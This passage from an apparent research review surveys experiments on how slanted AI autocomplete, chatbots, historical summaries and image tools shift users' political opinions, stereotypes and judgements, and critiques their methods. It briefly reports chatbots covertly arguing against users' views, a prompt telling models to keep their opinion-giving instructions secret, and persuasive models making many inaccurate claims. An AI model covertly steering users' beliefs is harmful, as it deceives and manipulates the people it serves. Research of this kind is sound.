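In the other task, each participant played a mayor dividing money between four public services. The chatbot commented on the participant's first plan and answered questions, and the participant then submitted a final plan. The table shows the average change in each service's share, in percentage points, for people whose chatbot opposed their party. An asterisk marks a change that differed significantly from the change with the neutral chatbot.

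| Participants and chatbot | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, conservative chatbot | −5.7* | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5* |
| Republicans, liberal chatbot | +5.0* | +3.4 | −6.6* | −1.8 |

All eight changes were in the direction of the chatbot's slant, though only four were significant. Almost half of the participants asked the chatbot what it would do. Participants lost nothing by following advice about an imaginary city, so the result is clearer evidence that they took slanted advice than that their values changed.

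### How the slant might work

Writing for one side may change the writer's mind. Williams-Ceci, whom Dolan interviewed, mentions three possible reasons. People may adjust their opinion to match what they have written, because a conflict between the two is uncomfortable. They may work out what they think from what they have written, especially if they had no firm view already. Or the arguments for one side may be easier to remember when the survey begins. The experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

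The first experiment included a fixed list of arguments to test whether the AI influenced people simply by giving them new information. If so, the list should have worked about as well as the autocomplete, but its effect was weaker. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of the influence comes from people putting the tool's viewpoints into their own writing. But the weaker effect could also have other causes, because the suggestions appeared during the writing and continued what the participant had just typed, while the list came beforehand and may have been easier to skim. Participants who accepted no suggestions also shifted, which suggests that people didn't have to adopt the tool's words to be influenced.

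They may have adopted the assistant's ideas instead. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 19 people write with a similar tool, then played back each session and asked what the writer had been thinking at each point. Many had stopped looking for their own arguments and instead checked whether they agreed with the tool's. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Participants still felt in control because they could delete anything.

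Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment, sorting the text into 20 topics, such as mental health. Seeing suggestions on a topic strongly predicted whether people wrote about it in their essays, even after the researchers accounted for text copied from the tool. Some of this correlation probably comes from users influencing the suggestions, because the tool continued their own text, so someone who brought up loneliness would get suggestions about it.

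The partisan chatbots also seem to have influenced users by directing their attention to certain themes. Fisher and colleagues used GPT-4 to label the persuasion techniques and themes in the budget conversations. The three versions used similar techniques, such as appeals to values and to authority, but stressed different themes. For example, the conservative version talked more about security and the liberal one more about fairness. A user can come away from such a conversation with a one-sided view even after checking each statement and finding nothing wrong.

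Finally, people may be less critical of the AI because they take it for a neutral expert. In the 2023 experiment, 84% of users who shared the tool's opinion said it was knowledgeable, and only 15% of those who disagreed with it said it was not. These figures show that users trusted the tool, but not that trust made it persuasive. To test whether it did, researchers have to vary how much people trust the AI.

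*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans. Each held a misconception about economics, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, and discussed it with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to correct it truthfully. Before the conversation, some read that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards sources that favour the party opposing their own. A stronger version of this message added a photo of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

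Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28% less, with the stronger warning. Trust in the AI's neutrality therefore explains some of its influence, but most of the effect remained. Warned participants wrote more and argued back. The experiment also shows a drawback of such warnings, which here made the AI less effective at correcting people's mistakes.

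### Whether warnings and knowledge help

In the second autocomplete experiment, the researchers told some people that the AI was biased before they wrote, and told others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift. Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped" (*AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*).

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports later, more encouraging evidence from two experiments with 3,208 Americans. In the first, GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy with participants. In the second, Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 political questions with each participant. Orchinik and Rand instructed both models to change participants' minds. Some participants first read a short text explaining that developers or users can prompt AI models to persuade, and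 that the models may stress one side of an issue.

This warning reduced the change in attitudes by 48% (95% confidence interval: 37% to 60%). It did not significantly reduce trust in AI in general. In the second experiment, some people also learned which position the AI would argue for, but this made no significant difference.

The 48% is an average of percentage reductions on different issues. In absolute terms, warnings reduced the change in people's answers by an average of 2.06 points on a 100-point scale, while people without a warning moved by an average of 8.42 points. That suggests a reduction of about a quarter rather than a half, though the two averages may weight the experiments differently. The 8.42 points also include some change that isn't persuasion, because the AI usually argued against the participant's first answer, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder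 one the second time anyway. A warning can't prevent that part of the change, so it may reduce actual persuasion by more than a quarter.

The results may differ from those of the autocomplete experiment because the warnings were worded differently. Science News compares the autocomplete warning to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which doesn't suggest a motive, whereas Orchinik and Rand told people that the AI might be trying to persuade them. The kind of assistant could matter too. People can argue with a chatbot, as DiGiuseppe and Robison observed, but an autocomplete tool only suggests the next few words of the user's own essay. The autocomplete experiment may also have been too small to detect a reduction as modest as 28%, because it divided 1,097 people between several groups.

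Noticing a chatbot's bias without a warning may not help people resist it. Of the people who talked to one of Fisher and colleagues' partisan chatbots, 54% said it was probably or definitely biased, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Those who recognised the bias shifted about as much as those who didn't. However, only about 100 people recognised it, which is too few to rule out a moderate benefit. They may also have recognised it because the chatbot contradicted them, which would make the two groups hard to compare.

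Fisher and colleagues are more hopeful about general knowledge of AI. Among Democrats discussing conservative-backed topics, those who said they knew more about AI than most people shifted significantly less towards the conservative side. The budget task showed only weak signs of such an effect. The researchers describe knowledge as a control variable, which on its own shows whether knowledgeable people shifted less overall, not whether a slanted chatbot affected them less than others. Participants also rated their own knowledge, and those who think they know a lot about AI may differ from others in education or confidence.

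Knowing more about AI could even create false confidence. *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a study in which people used ChatGPT to answer questions from a law school admission test. Those who knew more about AI were more confident about their results but worse at judging them. The study tested how people judged their own performance, not political slant, so it doesn't directly contradict Fisher and colleagues. But it suggests that people who understand AI may still fail to notice when it affects them.

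### How far deliberate persuasion can go

Few users of the slanted autocomplete tools and partisan chatbots would have seen them as opponents in a debate. Two large projects published in late 2025 show what models can do when instructed to change someone's mind.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Compared with a control group, the conversations moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. The most effective instruction was to give many facts and evidence, but in the most persuasive conditions about 30% of the models' factual claims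 were inaccurate.

A conversation with a model was 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, which fits the finding that autocomplete worked better than a fixed list. A month later, 36–42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

People seem harder to persuade about candidates than about issues. In an experiment that Lin, Czarnek and colleagues published in Nature, more than 2,000 Americans talked to an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Their preferences moved by a couple of points out of 100, according to Scientific American. Rand, one of the researchers, called this "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than that of campaign advertisements. Many still felt persuaded a month later. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect might differ in a real campaign, as Nature Asia notes.

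These models are no longer the strongest persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion contest, and elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive than the experts.

### Limits of the experiments

The researchers chose strong slants. Jakesch and colleagues wanted to find out what a slanted model could do, and had to stop theirs from agreeing with its users. Ordinary chatbots often do agree with users, because training makes them sycophantic, and their default slant is usually milder than the one produced by an instruction like "explain why social media is bad". The effects of an induced slant are therefore closer to an upper limit for a single session than to an estimate of what people experience. Shu and colleagues have compared induced and default slants directly. The effects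 of a weak slant might add up to more over many sessions, but none of these experiments tested repeated use.

The choice of topics probably also made people easier to persuade. Fisher and colleagues picked subjects that few participants knew, and Jakesch and colleagues avoided issues on which people have entrenched views. The second autocomplete experiment included a harder test, the death penalty, and the shift it found is the best evidence that views on familiar issues can change too. Naaman told Science News that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania could decide an election, but the experiment measured survey answers, and someone who moves from 4 to 3.5 on fracking may vote as before.

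Most of the participants were paid volunteers from online survey platforms, who may be more used to following instructions on a screen than other people. In the 2023 experiment, they earned $1.50 for about six minutes' work. The tool influenced the essays of those who finished fastest almost twice as much as the essays of those who took four to six minutes. The effect was still significant in the slower group, so haste can't explain all of it. Six in ten participants leaned liberal, and Fisher and colleagues recruited only Democrats and Republicans, leaving out independents, who may have weaker party loyalties.

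Neither the autocomplete experiments nor Fisher and colleagues' study checked whether the changes in attitude lasted. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that more than half of such a change disappears within a month, but their participants had followed an argument about the issue. People who picked up an opinion while writing might forget it sooner, or keep it longer because they think of it as their own.

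Participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted. This is unlikely to explain the 2023 result, since only about 14% mentioned the tool's effect on opinions when asked about the purpose of the study. The risk is greater when people answer the same question just before and just after a conversation, as they did in Fisher and colleagues' opinion task. In the experiments on warnings, guessing could have the opposite effect, because people who have just read that an AI may try to manipulate them have a reason to report an unchanged opinion even if their opinion has changed. Orchinik and Rand partly guarded against this in their first experiment by also asking people to choose which of two housing organisations should receive a $100 donation, but that choice was only one of the five answers they averaged.

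## Experiments with the slant that chatbots show by default

A few researchers have measured how people's attitudes change when they use a chatbot that hasn't been told which side to take. Their studies are the most direct evidence on whether users absorb a chatbot's bias, because the slant is the model's own and should be about as strong as what ordinary users encounter. But this slant is usually weak, so the studies need many participants to distinguish a small effect from none.

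### Two little-known protests

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read short summaries of two historical events. One was the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for five days. The other was the Third World Liberation Front protests of 1968, when university students demanded courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour. These protests led to the creation of Ethnic Studies departments.

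Each participant read either Wikipedia's account of the two events or one of three versions by OpenAI's GPT-4o. For the default version, the researchers told the model to write as a "historian and teacher". For the other two, they used survey data to give it liberal or conservative opinions. After each summary, participants answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged them across both events.

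All the AI summaries were factually accurate, but an accurate text can favour a side through what it emphasises. In an invented example, one writer reports that 65,000 workers stood together for five days in the country's first general strike, while another reports that the country's first general strike deprived Seattle of 65,000 workers for five days. The first version invites sympathy for the strikers and the second for the city.

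| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

All three differences are statistically significant, and the two events gave similar results when the researchers analysed them separately. A d of 0.14 means that a random reader of the default summaries has about a 54% chance of being more liberal than a random reader of Wikipedia. On the researchers' scale, where 3 is "moderate" and 4 is "somewhat liberal", readers moved a tenth of the distance between the two. Shu and colleagues make the change sound larger than it is by describing it as a shift from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one.

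### How much the result can bear

The default summaries had no significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately, although they did on everyone together. This is less contradictory than it sounds. If *n* people read each of two texts, the standard error of d, which measures how much it varies by chance, is roughly

√(2/*n*).

If the groups were equal in size, about 478 people read each version, and any effect above *d* = 0.13 would be significant. If a third of them were conservatives, that leaves about 159 per version, and the threshold for conservatives rises to 0.22. An effect of 0.14 would therefore usually go undetected in each ideological group, even if it were the same in all three. The liberal-framed summaries had a larger effect, which was significant in every group.

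By the same arithmetic, the overall result is fragile, since 0.14 is barely above the threshold. Shu and colleagues also ran Bayesian tests, which can favour "no effect" rather than just fail to find one. These gave moderate support for no effect in each ideological group. Such tests have trouble telling a very small effect from none, so they don't refute the overall result. But part of the 0.10 points could also have come from having slightly more liberals among the people who read the default version.

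The experiment compares GPT-4o's default version with Wikipedia, which is not a neutral standard. It had no group that read nothing, so the gap could mean that GPT-4o leans left, that Wikipedia leans right, or a little of both. The midpoint between the averages for the deliberately liberal and conservative versions, about 3.52, offers another comparison. The default version falls about 0.05 points to the liberal side of it and Wikipedia about 0.05 points to the conservative side. That midpoint isn't necessarily neutral either, because GPT-4o may have followed the liberal instruction more fully than the conservative one. In *AI’s hidden bias* (2026), a Yale University press release about the study, Karell defends Wikipedia on the grounds that it is open about how people edit its entries, while the development of chatbots is opaque.

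The default prompt may also have caused the slant, because it told the model to write as a historian and the model may copy the emphases of academic historians. Shu and colleagues tried a simpler instruction that gave GPT-4o no role, and the liberal framing remained. It also appeared in summaries of many similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots against black people, so the role and the choice of events probably didn't create the slant. But participants read about only two events, so the effect on readers may not be equally general.

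In *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026), Karell said that the researchers would probably have found no effect if they had chosen well-known events, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, because many people already have strong views about them. He had thought a null result quite likely even for the obscure events they chose.

The conservative-framed summaries had a significant effect only on conservative readers. The liberal-framed summaries also influenced conservatives, so resistance to texts that contradict one's politics does not fully explain the result. Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative instruction may have conflicted with what the model had learned and made those summaries less persuasive.

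The experiment does not show that the default slant comes from training data. Yale University attributes the slant to biases from training, which "can carry over" from leanings in the data. That is possible, but GPT-4o's training data are secret, and the researchers note that bias can enter at several stages of training.

### Voters and the 2024 candidates

An older and better-known experiment, from the 2024 US presidential campaign, reported a result that looks much larger. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) had 695 registered voters discuss Joe Biden and Donald Trump with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo for five exchanges. All three models had chosen Biden in 100 out of 100 simulated votes. Before and after the conversation, each voter divided 100 points between the two candidates to show how strongly they leaned towards each.

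Biden's average rose from 50.8 to 52.4 points. When the researchers counted everyone who gave a candidate more than 50 points as a vote for him, Biden's lead grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The lead grew more than the average because a small move across the 50-point line counts as a whole vote. Only 36 people crossed or reached that line, including 16 of the 66 who had been exactly neutral and moved to Biden. When the researchers treated everyone between 40 and 60 points as undecided, the lead grew similarly, from 0.3 to 3.7 percentage points.

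Another 240 voters wrote about the candidates without talking to a model. Compared with this control group, voters moved towards Biden by 1.7 points after talking to Claude, 1.5 after talking to Llama and 2.3 after talking to GPT-4. Potter and colleagues collected most of the control data on days when nobody was talking to the models, so assignment to the groups was not fully random. But the groups had similar demographics and initial preferences, which makes a serious distortion unlikely.

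The instructions are a bigger problem. The prompt didn't tell the models to persuade, but it required them to lead a subjective comparison of Biden and Trump, include their "own subjective thoughts" in every reply, and keep this instruction secret. Claude and GPT-4 don't usually behave this way. When asked to vote in the simulated election, they refused more than half the time until the researchers moved the election to "a virtual world". The direction of the slant therefore came from the models, but the prompt probably made the slant stronger than in an ordinary conversation.

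It is also unclear whether the slant caused people's views to shift. Llama gave the most pro-Biden replies and had the smallest effect relative to the control group, while GPT-4 gave the least pro-Biden replies and had the largest, although these differences in effect could easily be due to chance. Stronger support for Biden in the replies went with larger shifts towards him among neutral voters, but not among Trump supporters, some of whom complained about the models' bias. Of the 312 Trump supporters, 58 moved towards Biden and 15 moved further towards Trump. One participant who had talked to a more balanced model said it made valid points about the economy and immigration under Biden and "wasn't biased".

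Biden's rating rose from 3.6 to 3.9 out of 10 after the conversations and Trump's rose from 3.7 to 3.8, which suggests that people also responded to favourable information about each candidate. Potter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say which feature of the conversations changed voters' minds. They measured preferences only once afterwards, a few weeks before Biden left the race.

Comparing models before and after post-training gives another reason not to blame pretraining data alone for the slant. Mixtral chose Biden in 47 of 100 simulated votes before post-training and every time after it.

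### Tests with newer models

The most careful later experiment found no effect of default slant, although the same researchers had earlier reported one in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). In the earlier study, run in early 2025, they asked about 1,500 people for their views on policy proposals and gave them a chatbot for some of the questions. People were 5 percentage points more likely to agree with the model's position when they had used the chatbot. But they typically spent nearly four minutes on a question with the chatbot and 16 seconds on one without it, so extra time to think, or information from any source, might have produced the same change.

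In a 2026 revision of their paper, Aldahoul and colleagues report a preregistered experiment with 1,523 participants. Each participant considered four proposals, on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Before answering, they either had no conversation or talked for three minutes to a model that leaned left on the topic, one that leaned right, or one instructed to present both sides. On gun control, for instance, the left-leaning models included Gemini 2.5 Pro and the right-leaning ones included Grok 4.3. Some of the slanted models had instructions to argue for a side, while others had instructions only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

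The researchers compared people who had talked to left-leaning models with people who had talked to right-leaning ones, which cancels out the effect of having any conversation at all. For models without instructions to argue, the odds ratio was 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.17), where 1 means no effect and a higher number means that people moved towards their model's side. Models instructed to argue moved people by about 10.6 percentage points more.

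Many null results mean only that a study was too small. This one is more informative, because Aldahoul and colleagues had decided in advance that the smallest effect they would consider meaningful was an odds ratio of 1.25 for each side, or about 1.56 when comparing the two sides. The confidence interval excludes that. It also excludes an effect as large as the one on readers of the history summaries. A standard approximation for converting between the two measures is

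ln(odds ratio) ≈ d × π/√3,

which turns a d of 0.14 into an odds ratio of about 1.29 for one side.

The difference may arise because people have firmer views on gun control than on a strike in 1919, or because participants received hardly any slant. Aldahoul and colleagues chose the models by their answers to survey questions, and a model that leans one way in a questionnaire may not do so when it explains a proposal. Conversations with models that behaved naturally ended on the model's supposed side only 50% of the time, compared with 60% for models instructed to argue. The experiment is therefore better evidence that ordinary chats about these issues don't persuade people than that people resist a slant when they encounter one.

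In a separate test, the researchers gave five newer models political questions that Americans had asked ChatGPT. Three LLM judges then rated the new replies and ChatGPT's original ones. Depending on the model, a majority of judges called 64% to 81% of the replies neutral. The remaining replies leaned liberal more often than conservative. The judges often disagreed, but the result is consistent with ordinary users seeing a weaker slant than questionnaires suggest.

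Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) found in *DeliberationBench* that ordinary conversations with chatbots changed people's views, but did not find that it mattered which model people talked to. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters discussed a set of policy proposals, and the rest talked about travel. The proposals included giving every adult $1,000 a month and phasing out emissions from coal, but about half concerned rules for chatbots.

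On US policy questions, individual answers changed by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10. This figure counts changes in both directions, so it includes people who just answered a little differently the second time. The average shifts on each proposal, which are more informative, resembled those in earlier deliberative polls, where citizens read balanced material, question experts and then discuss an issue in small groups. The shifts among people who had talked with a chatbot about travel did not, so merely using a chatbot can't explain the resemblance.

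The six models did not differ significantly overall in their effect on people's views. They may share a slant, as the nearly identical stances in IssueBench suggest, or they may have persuaded people mainly by giving them relevant information. The resemblance to deliberative polls favours the second explanation, although Hewitt and colleagues point out that somebody has to choose the material for those polls too. Unlike the polls, the conversations did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together, possibly because chatbots tend to agree with their users. Because the researchers compared the shifts with those in the polls rather than measuring them on a left–right scale, the study can't show whether a default political slant persuaded anyone.

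### Comparing the sizes

Three of the studies allow a rough comparison using Cohen's d. Most voters in Potter and colleagues' study were close to one end of the scale. Biden's supporters averaged 93 points for Biden and Trump's supporters averaged 8, so the standard deviation was at least 40. The shifts of 1.5 to 2.3 points therefore correspond to a d of at most 0.04 to 0.06. The table converts Aldahoul and colleagues' odds ratios for each side to d, relative to people who had a balanced conversation or none. Positive numbers mean a move towards the model's side.

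| Study | What people did | Default slant | Deliberate slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues | Read two history summaries | 0.14 | 0.28 liberal, 0.13 conservative |
| Potter and colleagues | Discussed Biden and Trump for five exchanges | 0.04–0.06, with a prompt to give opinions | Not tested |
| Aldahoul and colleagues | Discussed a policy for three minutes | About 0 | 0.24 liberal, 0.42 conservative |

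Measured this way, the shift among voters is less than half the size of the shift among readers of the history summaries. The smaller shift could still matter more in a close election, and voters' choice between two presidential candidates may be harder to change than readers' views of strikes.

Karell considers it possible that small effects add up over repeated use, but none of the studies in the table tested this. An experiment with a deliberately slanted chatbot suggests that the total could remain small. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot that covertly argued against users' views on universal basic income shifted those views by only 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of a single openly persuasive conversation.

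## Experiments that follow a bias from its source to people's judgements

The experiments on users all began with a slanted output, regardless of what had caused the slant. A few studies start earlier, with biased people, biased pictures or an unequal society, and measure more than one step on the way to users' judgements. Most of these studies deal with perception or gender stereotypes rather than politics.

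### From people to a network and back to people

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, followed one small bias through three stages. They first showed 50 people groups of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. The faces came from a series of 50 that changed gradually from a sad expression to a happy one, so each group had a correct answer. Exactly half of the groups were more sad. The researchers defined bias as

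bias = (share of groups judged "more sad") − 0.5.

The participants answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time, a bias of about 0.03. Most of this bias came from the first quarter of the task, when they answered "more sad" 56.7% of the time, compared with 51.9% afterwards.

In the second stage, the researchers trained a neural network on all 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new groups of faces, half of which were more sad. The network answered "more sad" for 65.3% of the groups. To find out why it had amplified the bias, they trained the same network on other sets of labels.

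| Training labels | Labels that were correct | "More sad" in the labels | "More sad" in the network's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 100% | 50% | 51% |
| True answers, with 3% switched to "more sad" | 97% | 53% | 53% |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 53% | 65% |
| Random answers with the same bias | 50% | 53% | 100% |

The last three sets had the same bias, but the network amplified it more when the labels were noisier, as expected of a model that chooses the majority label when a case is unclear. The participants had been wrong more than a third of the time, so the network had many unclear cases.

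In the third stage, 50 new people first judged 150 groups of faces on their own and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. For each of 300 more groups, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer, and could then change their own. When the network's answer differed from theirs, they changed their answer in 32.7% of cases.

Participants' first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's answer for each face, are more interesting. Over the 300 trials, 56.3% of these first answers were "more sad". The share rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last, so people had learned the network's tendency and were applying it themselves.

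Glickman and Sharot describe this as a feedback loop with a "snowball effect". But they didn't train a second network on the new participants' answers, so the experiment covers only one pass through the loop. Even in the last block, people were less biased than the network they had learned from. A second network might amplify the bias again, but the experiment doesn't show whether the bias would keep growing or level off.

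### Whether it matters that the adviser is an AI

For comparison, the researchers repeated the experiment with people in place of the network. In the second stage, new participants studied other people's answers to 100 groups of faces and then judged ten groups themselves. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not significantly different from the original 53.1%. When another 50 people worked with these answers instead of the network's, their own judgements hardly changed.

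The network gave different answers from the human advisers, and people also knew it was an AI. Glickman and Sharot separated these two differences by swapping the labels, so that some participants believed the network's answers came from a person and others believed human answers came from an AI.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Rise in "more sad" first answers (percentage points) | Gave way when the adviser disagreed |
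|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 6.4 | 32.7% |
| Network | Person | 3.9 | 16.8% |
| People | AI | 2.5 | 31.8% |
| People | Person | 0.9 (not significant) | 11.3% |

The label largely determined whether people gave in immediately during a disagreement. They did so about twice as often or more when they thought they were disagreeing with an AI. What they learned over time depended on both the label and the answers.

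The comparison doesn't show that an AI teaches bias more effectively than an equally biased person. The network answered "more sad" 65% of the time and the human advisers only 55%, so the humans had much less bias to pass on. A fairer test would use human advisers who answered "more sad" as often as the network did.

Each of these groups had only 50 people. In *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, Collins complains that this field has ignored the replication crisis, in which many published psychology results did not recur when other researchers repeated the experiments. His concern applies to the smaller differences in the table. The main result is more reliable because its Cohen's d is 0.84 and Glickman and Sharot found the same kind of learning in a different task.

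### Biased and accurate algorithms

In that task, 120 people watched 100 moving dots for a second and estimated what percentage were moving to the right. They worked with three algorithms in turn, for 30 trials each. One was always correct, one overestimated by about 25 percentage points on average, and one made large random errors in both directions. Participants had to decide how much weight to give the algorithm's answer before they saw it, so they couldn't simply copy it.

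When people worked with the biased algorithm, their own estimates were too high by 2.7 points on average, compared with 0.6 points when they worked alone. The accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. In follow-up experiments, 50 people used only the biased algorithm for five rounds, and 50 others used only the accurate one. The biased algorithm added 5.0 points of bias to people's estimates, about a fifth of its own bias, and the accurate one reduced the average error by 3.6 points; both effects grew with practice.

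People therefore seem to pick up bias through the same learning that lets them benefit from a good adviser. However, participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was equally large. Confidence may spread in a similar way. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,364 people in which those who saw a language model's answers and its stated confidence became more confident in their own answers.

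These results are hard to transfer to political attitudes. The direction of the dots has a correct answer, people don't hold long-standing opinions about it, and anyone who believes the computer is better at estimating it has a good reason to adjust. Few people think of gun control as a question with a correct answer that a computer is better at finding, and Aldahoul and colleagues found no effect of default slant on opinions about gun control and similar issues.

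### Pictures of financial managers

In their third experiment, which was closer to ordinary life, Glickman and Sharot asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed white men. Men of all races make up 44.3% of financial managers in the United States.

The experiment had 100 participants. In each of 100 trials, they saw photographs of six people, a man and a woman of each of three races (white, Asian and black), and clicked on the person they thought most likely to be a financial manager. One group then looked at the generated pictures, three at a time for a second and a half, while a control group looked at abstract fractal patterns. Afterwards everyone repeated the first task.

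| Person chosen | Before the AI pictures | After the AI pictures |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 32.4% | 38.2% |
| Asian woman | 20.2% | 17.1% |
| White woman | 14.9% | 14.4% |
| Asian man | 14.7% | 14.6% |
| Black woman | 11.1% | 10.1% |
| Black man | 6.6% | 5.6% |

In the control group, the share who chose the white man fell slightly, from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between the two groups' changes was a Cohen's d of 0.46, a large effect for such brief exposure to the pictures.

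Some of this effect may come from participants guessing what the researchers wanted, since they answered the same question immediately before and after seeing the pictures. The control group saw fractals, which don't hint at an expected answer, so it doesn't rule this out. A group that saw an equal mix of financial managers would have been a better comparison.

Glickman and Sharot also left out the training data, comparing the generated pictures only with labour statistics. Together with the work of Girrbach and colleagues and of Seshadri and colleagues on Stable Diffusion's training images, their experiment makes it plausible that bias passes from web images to people's judgements, but nobody has traced it through every step for the same occupation.

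### From national inequality to image search

In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) first searched Google Images for the word "person" in the main language of each of 37 countries, using connections that made each search appear to come from that country. They counted the men and women in the first 100 results, then compared the share of men with the country's score on the Global Gender Gap Index, which is based on women's position in the economy, education, health and politics.

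Countries with more gender inequality had a higher share of men in their image search results. The correlation was 0.47, and it was 0.50 when the researchers repeated the searches three months later in 52 countries. Inequality predicted about a quarter of the variation in the share of men. Men made up about 90% of the people in the results for Hungary and Turkey, about half for Iceland and Finland, and about 30% for Belgium.

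Vlasceanu and Amodio adjusted for women's share of the population and ran other checks, but other differences between countries could explain the correlation, as with press freedom and chatbots. The search results were also unstable. In the 30 countries they measured twice, the shares of men in the results correlated at only 0.60 over three months.

Unlike an image generator, an image search selects and ranks pictures that already exist, so its output depends on what people have published as well as on anything the search engine has learned. Ulloa, Richter and colleagues (2022), in *Representativeness and face-ism*, point out that different search engines give very different results under otherwise identical conditions. The ranking must therefore affect the results, and the share of men in Google's results is not a direct measure of society or of training data.

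Next, Vlasceanu and Amodio asked 130 Americans about four professions that most of them didn't know: chandler, draper, peruker (a wig-maker) and lapidary (a gem-cutter). Before seeing any pictures, participants tended to expect a man in each job. They then saw what looked like a page of image search results for each profession. For some professions, nine in ten of the people shown were men, as in the countries where search results were most male, and for others half were women.

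After seeing the balanced pages, 58% of participants said a woman was more likely to do the job, compared with 31% after the pages with mostly men. Participants also chose between a male and a female applicant for each job, and the balanced pages made them about 25 percentage points more likely to choose the woman. From a statistical analysis, the researchers estimated that about two-thirds of this effect came from the change in what people expected a member of the profession to look like. However, participants answered the two questions moments apart, and some may have chosen an applicant to match their previous answer.

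The pages with mostly men did not significantly change people's expectations, which already favoured men. Most of the difference between the two conditions came from the balanced pages, which weakened this existing stereotype. In a second experiment with 137 people, Vlasceanu and Amodio compared pages of 90% men with pages of 70% women. This time the mostly male pages made people expect men more often, but the mostly female pages moved expectations about three times as far in the other direction.

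The unfamiliar professions made the effect easier to detect, because the pictures were almost the only evidence people had. Someone who has just seen pictures of nine male perukers and one female peruker has some reason to think that most perukers are men, but not to reject a woman who applies for the job. People know much more about doctors and engineers, so pictures should affect their views of those professions less. Ulloa and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Kay in which image results shifted people's estimates of the gender balance of an occupation by only about 7%.

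### Pictures, text and age

Guilbeault and colleagues tested familiar occupations and compared pictures with text. They first collected Google's top 100 images for each of 3,495 social categories and had people label the faces. They measured gender on a scale from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men). For the 685 occupations they could match with US labour statistics, the average was 0.08 in the statistics and 0.15 in the images, so men made up about 54% of the workers in an average occupation and about 58% of the faces. In news text, the same occupations were neutral on average.

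In the experiment, 423 Americans each ran 22 Google searches. One group searched for pictures of occupations and another for descriptions of occupations in the news, while a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each search, participants rated which gender they associated with an occupation, on the same scale from −1 to 1.

The average strength of these associations, regardless of direction, was 0.06 higher in the picture group than in the text and control groups, which did not differ from each other. This difference is small on a scale where the strongest possible association is 1, but the difference for some occupations was much larger. For example, people rated the occupation of model −0.32 after reading about models and −0.62 after looking for pictures of them.

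Participants' ratings also correlated strongly (0.79) with the gender in the pictures and texts they uploaded. This is weaker evidence of influence than the comparison between groups, because participants chose what to upload. Someone who already thinks of engineers as men may be more likely to pick a picture of a man.

The same problem affects a later study of age. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos and found that women consistently appeared younger than men. Among celebrities on the film website IMDb, for example, the gap was 6.5 years. Yet US census data show no systematic age difference between working women and men. Nine language models had a similar association between gender and age. In GPT-2 Large, the more strongly a social category was associated with men,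 the more strongly it was associated with old age (correlation 0.87).

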